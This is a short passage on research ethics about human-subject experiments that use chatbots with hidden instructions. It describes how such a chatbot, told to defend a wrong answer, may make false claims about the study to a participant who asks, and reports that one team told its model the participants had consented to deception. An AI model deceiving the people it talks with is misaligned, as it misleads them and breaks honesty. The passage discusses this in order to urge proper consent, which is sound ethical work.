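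Such consent matters most for live chatbots with hidden instructions. A script can't answer questions, but a chatbot can, and a participant may ask it whether it is sure or whether somebody has told it what to say. If the chatbot is instructed to defend a wrong answer, it may well reply with a false claim about the study, one that no researcher wrote and no ethics board reviewed. Jones and colleagues told the model in its prompt that participants had consented to temporary deception, and anyone who runs such an experiment should make sure this is true.
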